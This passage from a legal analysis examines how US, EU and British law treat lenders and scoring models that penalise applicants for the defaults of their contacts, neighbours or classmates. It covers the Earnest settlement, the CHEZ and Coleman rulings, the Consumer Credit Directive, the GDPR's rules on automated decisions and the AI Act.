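| Harms Black applicants more, and nobody intended it | Open to challenge under the Fair Housing Act | The CFPB's rule excludes the claim; courts have yet to decide |
| Harms every group equally | No disparate-impact claim | No disparate-impact claim |

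A bank that used one network score for both mortgages and credit cards would therefore face a disparate-impact claim over the mortgages but might not face one over the cards. This gives banks that sell both kinds of loan a reason to keep testing all their models. An anonymous commenter on the CFPB's proposal predicted that banks would barely change their compliance programmes, because private plaintiffs and states could still bring such claims. Online lenders that offer only personal or student loans have less reason to keep testing, and they are the companies most associated with new kinds of data.

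Private plaintiffs will have to do more of the enforcement. Husch Blackwell lists the Department of Housing and Urban Development, which enforces the Fair Housing Act, among the agencies that have rejected or stepped back from disparate impact. Individuals and fair housing groups can still sue, but a lawsuit costs them far more than a complaint to the government, and they cannot demand a lender's records before they file.

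### Earnest and the defaults of classmates

A state attorney general does have that power, and Massachusetts used it to investigate the student lender Earnest, which settled in July 2025 for $2.5 million. The *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office sets out the allegations. Earnest denied them and any violation of the law, and said it was settling to avoid the uncertainty of litigation.

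From 2015, Earnest refinanced student loans using a scorecard, a model whose inputs and weights its staff had chosen by hand. Until 13 September 2017, one input was the cohort default rate of the applicant's college, a US Department of Education measure of how often a college's former students default on their federal loans. Earnest converted this rate into a subscore within the overall score, which helped determine approval and interest rates. The state alleged that the variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalized in both approvals and loan terms.

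The state also made allegations that bear on how anyone would discover such a penalty:

- Earnest did not test its models for disparate impact, or test the effect of particular inputs.
- Its compliance officer was supposed to receive written certification that each new criterion met fair lending policy, and never received one.
- When staff turned down an applicant by hand, they chose the reasons from a drop-down menu that at times omitted some educational variables, including the college's default rate. If the true reason was missing, they picked another.
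- An automated system for generating reasons sometimes failed to produce a specific one. Staff then had to explain the refusal without knowing why the model had made it.

An applicant could therefore have been denied a loan partly because of former students' defaults and received a letter giving a different reason. The state also alleged that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to reproduce decisions made on the refinancing applications. Such a model could continue to apply an old penalty after the lender had deleted the variable that caused it, because the decisions it imitates already include the penalty.

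This is the closest that public enforcement has come to a case about penalizing people for their associates. The cohort default rate is a group average based entirely on other people's repayment records, so new defaults by a college's former students could lower a graduate's subscore. The disputes over American Express and Upstart involved similar ideas, but neither ended in an enforcement case.

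The case differs from penalizing a borrower for a friend's or a brother's default. Staff chose the variable openly, whereas a network model would learn its own weights. The state objected to the variable's racial effect, not to judging people by their classmates. It published no figures for the size of the racial gap, and no court considered whether the variable predicted repayment well enough to justify the harm.

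The remedy covers more than the complaint alleged. Earnest may not use the cohort default rate or a college's rank in any current or future model. This ban protects white and Black graduates of colleges with many defaulters equally, which a remedy aimed only at the racial gap would not guarantee. Earnest also agreed not to ask loan applicants for access to their social media accounts, although none of the allegations concerned such access. It must test its models every year and use methods that keep them interpretable.

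The settlement binds only Earnest, and its ban is narrow. For instance, the ban does not include the average earnings of a college's graduates, a variable Upstart used after dropping test scores. Earnest could adopt that variable if its annual tests showed no legal problem.

The 2026 rule has also weakened part of Massachusetts's legal theory. The state alleged that Earnest broke the federal credit act each time it used the default rate, and thereby broke the state's consumer protection law. A new case could not rely on that argument as long as courts accept the CFPB's reading of the act. But Massachusetts separately alleged that using the default rate was an unfair practice under state law, and the CFPB's rule does not change the state's definition of unfairness.

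### What other states do

On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance confirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in lending, housing, jobs, education and healthcare. They promised to continue enforcing these protections, according to Smith (2026) in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. Guidance creates no new rights, so a borrower's legal position depends on each state's statutes.

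State protections against disparate impact can be uneven, as in California. The state's fair housing statute makes housing providers and home lenders liable for discriminatory effects regardless of intent, but the Unruh Act, its general civil rights law for businesses, usually requires proof of intentional discrimination. A Californian refused a mortgage because of friends' records could therefore bring a disparate-impact claim under state law, while someone refused a credit card for the same reason generally could not do so under the Unruh Act.

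New Jersey has gone further, with disparate-impact rules that took effect in late 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group for home lenders, sued to block them in September 2026. Its lawyers called the rules "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation" (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). The association's main complaint is that the state pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

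The conflict is most serious for a lender that closes a gap by scoring applicants differently according to race, and weaker for one that removes an input from everybody's score. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for throwing out a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had passed. But it also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair chance. By analogy, a lender that left friends' records out of a new model for all applicants would be legally safer than one that reversed particular decisions after seeing the results by race.

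## European Union and British law

European laws on discrimination, consumer credit, data protection and artificial intelligence can all apply to the same loan decision. For example, Marta, who has never missed a payment, applies for €5,000 through a lender's phone app, which reads her address book. The lender matches the numbers with its own records, finds that several of her contacts have defaulted, lowers her score and refuses the loan.

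### A mother and a shopkeeper

EU law can protect a person from discrimination because of another person's trait. The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Coleman v Attridge Law and Steve Law* (2008). Sharon Coleman, a legal secretary in London, was the main carer of a son with a serious breathing condition. She said her employer had refused to return her to her old job after maternity leave, denied her the flexible hours that parents of non-disabled children had, and threatened to dismiss her for lateness.

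The Court of Justice held that the EU directive on equality at work, which sets out what member states' national laws must achieve, bans worse treatment on the ground of disability, whoever has the disability. Four governments, including the British, had argued that it protected only employees who were disabled themselves. In *Bervidi* (2025) the Court extended the principle to neutral workplace rules that disadvantage parents caring for a disabled child.

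*Coleman* does not help Marta. Her lender marked her down for her contacts' defaults, which are not on the directive's list of protected grounds, and the Court treats that list as closed. Even if the lender had marked her down because her contacts were disabled, the directive would not apply, since it covers only employment. British law would help her in that case, because the Equality Act 2010 bans direct discrimination in services such as lending even when the protected characteristic belongs to someone else. American credit rules also distinguish an associate's protected traits from an associate's conduct.

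The European Court of Justice's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015) is closer to Marta's problem. Anelia Nikolova ran a grocer's shop in a mostly Roma district of Dupnitsa, Bulgaria. The electricity company CHEZ had put every meter in the district on pylons, six to seven metres up, citing tampering and illegal connections. In other districts the meters were 1.7 metres from the ground. Nikolova could not read hers and suspected the company was overcharging her.

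Nikolova is not Roma, but the Court held that EU race discrimination law protected her too, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. It also told the Bulgarian court to consider that most residents had apparently done nothing wrong and "cannot be held accountable" for what others did. This is almost explicitly an objection to guilt by association. But the Court raised it only when discussing whether the company could justify a measure that mainly affected Roma, so customers in a district with no ethnic majority could not have used it.

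### Neighbours' records after CHEZ

Suppose Marta, like Nikolova, is not Roma but lives in a mostly Roma district, and the defaulters in her address book are her neighbours. If the lender adopted or kept its rule because of the neighbours' ethnicity, it has discriminated directly, and it cannot defend the rule by showing that it is useful. In *CHEZ*, the signs of such a motive included that the company placed meters high up only in Roma districts, had said in other cases that Roma were mainly to blame, and failed to produce evidence when the Bulgarian court asked for it. Facts like these can shift the burden of proof to the company.

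A network model trained on all customers would probably leave no such evidence of motive. Marta would then have to rely on indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. Suppose the rule refuses 40 of 100 Roma applicants and 90 of 900 others, or 40 per cent against 10. The lender would have to justify the rule in four steps:

1. It has a legitimate aim, such as avoiding bad loans.
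2. It has evidence that contacts' defaults predict default now. CHEZ could not simply call the tampering "common knowledge", and had to explain why a serious risk remained years later.
3. No less harmful measure would do, such as looking at Marta's bank transactions or giving her own record more weight.
4. The harm is not out of proportion to the aim.

The fourth step goes beyond the American three-step claim, in which a lender wins if its practice is justified and nobody can point to a better alternative. In Europe, an accurate penalty with no good substitute could still fail. The Court left the decision to the Bulgarian court, but thought the practice of mounting meters on pylons would probably fail, and stressed that it was offensive and stigmatising. A low score is less public, but Marta cannot check her contacts' records, just as Nikolova could not read her meter.

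It is unsettled whether the race directive covers loans. The directive covers services available to the public, and Langenbucher notes that lawyers do not usually regard credit as one, so lending discrimination was long a matter for national law. The Court, however, refuses to read the directive's scope narrowly.

In 2018 Finland's discrimination tribunal ruled against the lender Svea Ekonomi over a similar score. The company had refused a man credit for an online purchase, although he had no payment defaults. The score rated him lower for his sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence, based on statistics about how other people had paid, and nobody had examined his own finances. Three of those inputs were protected traits, so the ruling does not settle how the law would treat a score built from phone contacts alone.

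### Who can sue in Britain

Britain wrote the *CHEZ* principle into statute as section 19A of the Equality Act, which took effect on 1 January 2024. Someone without a protected characteristic can now claim indirect discrimination if a rule puts people with that characteristic at a particular disadvantage, puts the claimant at "substantively the same disadvantage", and is not a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

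If Marta's lender were British, the 40 refused Roma applicants could bring an ordinary claim and Marta could use section 19A. The position of the other 89 people the rule refused is less clear, because their defaulting contacts may live nowhere near a Roma district. Section 19A seems to cover them, since its wording does not require any tie to the protected group. *British Airways v Rollett* (2024), decided under the older law, supports this reading. In that case, an appeal tribunal let a man with caring duties challenge a change of work schedules that disadvantaged women, although his only link to them was that he had the same difficulty.

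On that reading, if the rule about siblings refuses a much larger share of one ethnic group than of others, Nora could challenge it alongside that group's members. If it affects ethnic groups equally, as in the earlier example, nobody could challenge it.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

The European Union's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023), known as the Consumer Credit Directive, restricts lenders' use of data from social networks. Under Article 18(3), in the text published by the Council of the EU, social networks "shall not be considered as an external source" for judging whether a consumer can repay. Article 19(5) stops lenders from using personal data from social networks that they find in credit databases. The preamble is broader, excluding any information "obtained from social networks".

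These rules would bar the method in the Facebook patent. They may not cover Marta's address book, because the directive does not define "social networks" and a list of phone numbers is not a social network in the ordinary sense. Contacts from a messaging app are harder to classify.

An earlier sentence in the same article gives Marta a better argument. It requires the lender to rely on accurate, relevant facts about "the consumer's income and expenses" and other "financial and economic circumstances", and the information must be necessary and proportionate. Marta can argue that her contacts' defaults are part of their circumstances, not hers. The lender could answer that the preamble also refers to a borrower's "propensity to repay", and that her friends' records are evidence of hers. Marta's reading fits the text better, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

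| What the lender uses | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Defaults of Marta's friends on a social network | Barred |
| Defaults of people in her phone's address book | Not expressly barred; probably unlawful if "the consumer's" circumstances means only her own |
| Money she sends her brother each month | Allowed, as one of her expenses |
| The record of someone who applies jointly with her | Allowed; the lender must judge their joint capacity to repay |
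| The average default rate of her postcode | Not expressly barred; open to the same argument as the address book |

The directive excludes mortgages and loans above €100,000. Within its scope, Article 6 bans conditions for getting credit that discriminate on the grounds listed in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Those grounds include social origin, property and birth as well as race and sex. A borrower scored lower for knowing poor people might therefore have a legal argument that is unavailable under American credit law, although Article 6 allows different conditions where objective criteria justify them.

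National laws had to apply the directive's rules from 20 November 2026. Austria did so through a new consumer credit act, according to *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), a statement by its retail association, the Handelsverband. Croatia's new law took effect on the same day (Poslovni dnevnik's *Od 20. studenog na snazi će biti novi zakon o potrošačkom kreditiranju* (2026)). But seven weeks before the deadline, the European Commission called on Cyprus and 15 other countries to finish putting the directive into national law, as Κωστάκη (2026) reported for the Cyprus News Agency in *Αιτιολογημένη γνώμη κατά Κύπρου και 15 κ-μ για μη κοινοποίηση μεταφοράς οδηγίας*. A directive does not itself bind private lenders, so in a country that is late, Marta could only ask a court to read the existing national law in line with it. The directive does not apply in Britain, which has no equivalent ban.

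### Whose data is it?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies directly to companies. It protects Marta's contacts as well as Marta. They gave the lender their repayment records when they borrowed, and the lender now uses those records to judge someone else. The lender needs a legal basis for this, and the new purpose has to be compatible with the original one. Under separate EU privacy rules, the app needs Marta's consent to read her address book, and a phone company generally needs consent before it shares call records, but Marta cannot consent for the people she calls.

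The lender would probably claim a legitimate interest in avoiding bad loans. The law allows this only if the interests of the people concerned do not override the lender's. No EU Court ruling settles whether they do when a lender uses contacts' defaults, so the practice is restricted and its legality is uncertain.

Some contact data will also count as sensitive. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, the Court held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation, so the strict rules on sensitive data applied. By the same reasoning, a record of frequent calls to members of one church could be data on Marta's religion, which the Consumer Credit Directive bars lenders from using. The Court has not said how strong the inference must be.

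In 1991, a British tribunal ruled on a case very like Marta's. Credit bureaus had been reporting the debts of other people who had lived at an applicant's address, including strangers who had moved out. The data protection registrar objected, and the tribunal agreed that this was unfair processing, though it still allowed bureaus to use records of people with the same surname who had lived there at the same time as the applicant. British bureaus now link two people's files only if they have a financial tie, such as a joint account, and either person can ask the bureau to remove the link after the tie ends. The ruling's reasoning would also cover Nora, because the tribunal did not consider whether the practice harmed one race more than another.

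### Decisions made by a machine

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. A company may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The person can usually demand human review and contest the result.

In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court ruled that credit bureaus cannot avoid this rule by leaving the final decision to the lender. A German bank had refused a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's largest credit bureau, which gave only an outline of how it calculated scores. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bureau that sold scores based on phone contacts would therefore have to meet the conditions of Article 22. The Court also doubted that the German law on scoring was a valid basis for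 such decisions. That law bars scores based only on address data, so it places only a narrow limit on judging people by their neighbours.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned how much the person can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company could explain how far a change in the data would have changed the result. For Marta, that would be close to a neighbour-swap test on her own application, showing that the lender would have approved her if none of her contacts had defaulted.

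A full explanation might reveal other people's defaults. If a company objects that an explanation would expose other people's data or a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. American notice rules don't provide for this review.

Article 22 does not cover decisions in which an employee plays a real part. The Consumer Credit Directive partly fills this large gap by giving consumers a right to an explanation and a human review whenever the assessment involves automated processing, even if a person made the final decision. Neither law would stop a reviewer from looking at Marta's contacts and confirming the refusal.

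The rules on automated decisions are also loosening. Since February 2026, British law has allowed most fully automated decisions as long as the company informs the person and lets them comment, reach a human and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a change to Article 22 of the GDPR under which an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make it easier for a lender to defend automatically refusing a loan.

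### The AI Act and social scoring

The EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI since February 2025. Its ban on social scoring covers systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and it applies to companies as well as governments. A score breaks the ban if it leads to either of two kinds of bad treatment:

- treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from;
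- treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the person's behaviour.

Marta could argue both points, since her address book has nothing to do with borrowing and her own behaviour was faultless. The lender would reply that defaults are financial data and that it used them to judge financial risk. The argument about context is stronger against a bank that buys call records than against a phone company that uses its own customers' unpaid bills to decide on a phone contract.

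The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban, which do not bind courts, support each side in part. They treat ordinary credit scoring as lawful when it uses income, expenses and other financial circumstances relevant to the loan and complies with consumer protection law. A lender that breaches the Consumer Credit Directive would lose that protection. The guidelines' examples of prohibited practices include a welfare agency that predicts fraud from unrelated facts, such as the nationality or ethnic origin of a claimant's spouse. This example penalises a claimant for an associate's origin, and the guidelines give no example about an associate's debts, so whether the ban covers Marta's case is unsettled.

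### Predicting crime

The AI Act also bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality. The ban does not cover Marta's lender, because failing to repay a loan is not normally a crime. A system like Chicago's first list, which scored people only on who had been arrested with them, would probably be illegal in the EU if police used it to predict who would shoot someone.

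The word "solely" weakens the ban. Police may use AI to support a human assessment already based on objective facts linking the person to a crime, so a force could still use associates' records alongside such facts. The act does not ban predicting who will become a victim, although it treats this as high-risk. The act does not bind British police, so it would not have stopped London's Gangs Violence Matrix.

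### Credit scoring as a high-risk use

The AI Act classes systems that judge people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so companies may use them only if they meet certain duties. Developers must manage risks, check training data for bias, keep records and allow human oversight. Before first using such a system, a lender must assess its effects on fundamental rights, including which groups it could harm. People refused credit can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision.

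None of these duties forbids the use of data on associates. The bias check focuses on discrimination that EU law already prohibits, so a penalty for having certain associates could pass if it fell evenly across protected groups. The act lets developers use sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, to look for bias, whereas American auditors usually have to estimate race. In the fundamental rights assessment, a lender could list people with defaulting contacts as a group at risk, but the act does not require this.

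The AI Act may not cover simple formulas, because it excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people, such as the fixed weights in the Facebook patent. It clearly covers graph neural networks. The Consumer Credit Directive and the GDPR apply to both kinds of system.

The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems already on the market by the start date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Marta's lender could launch its model before then and avoid most of these duties as long as it didn't change the design significantly.
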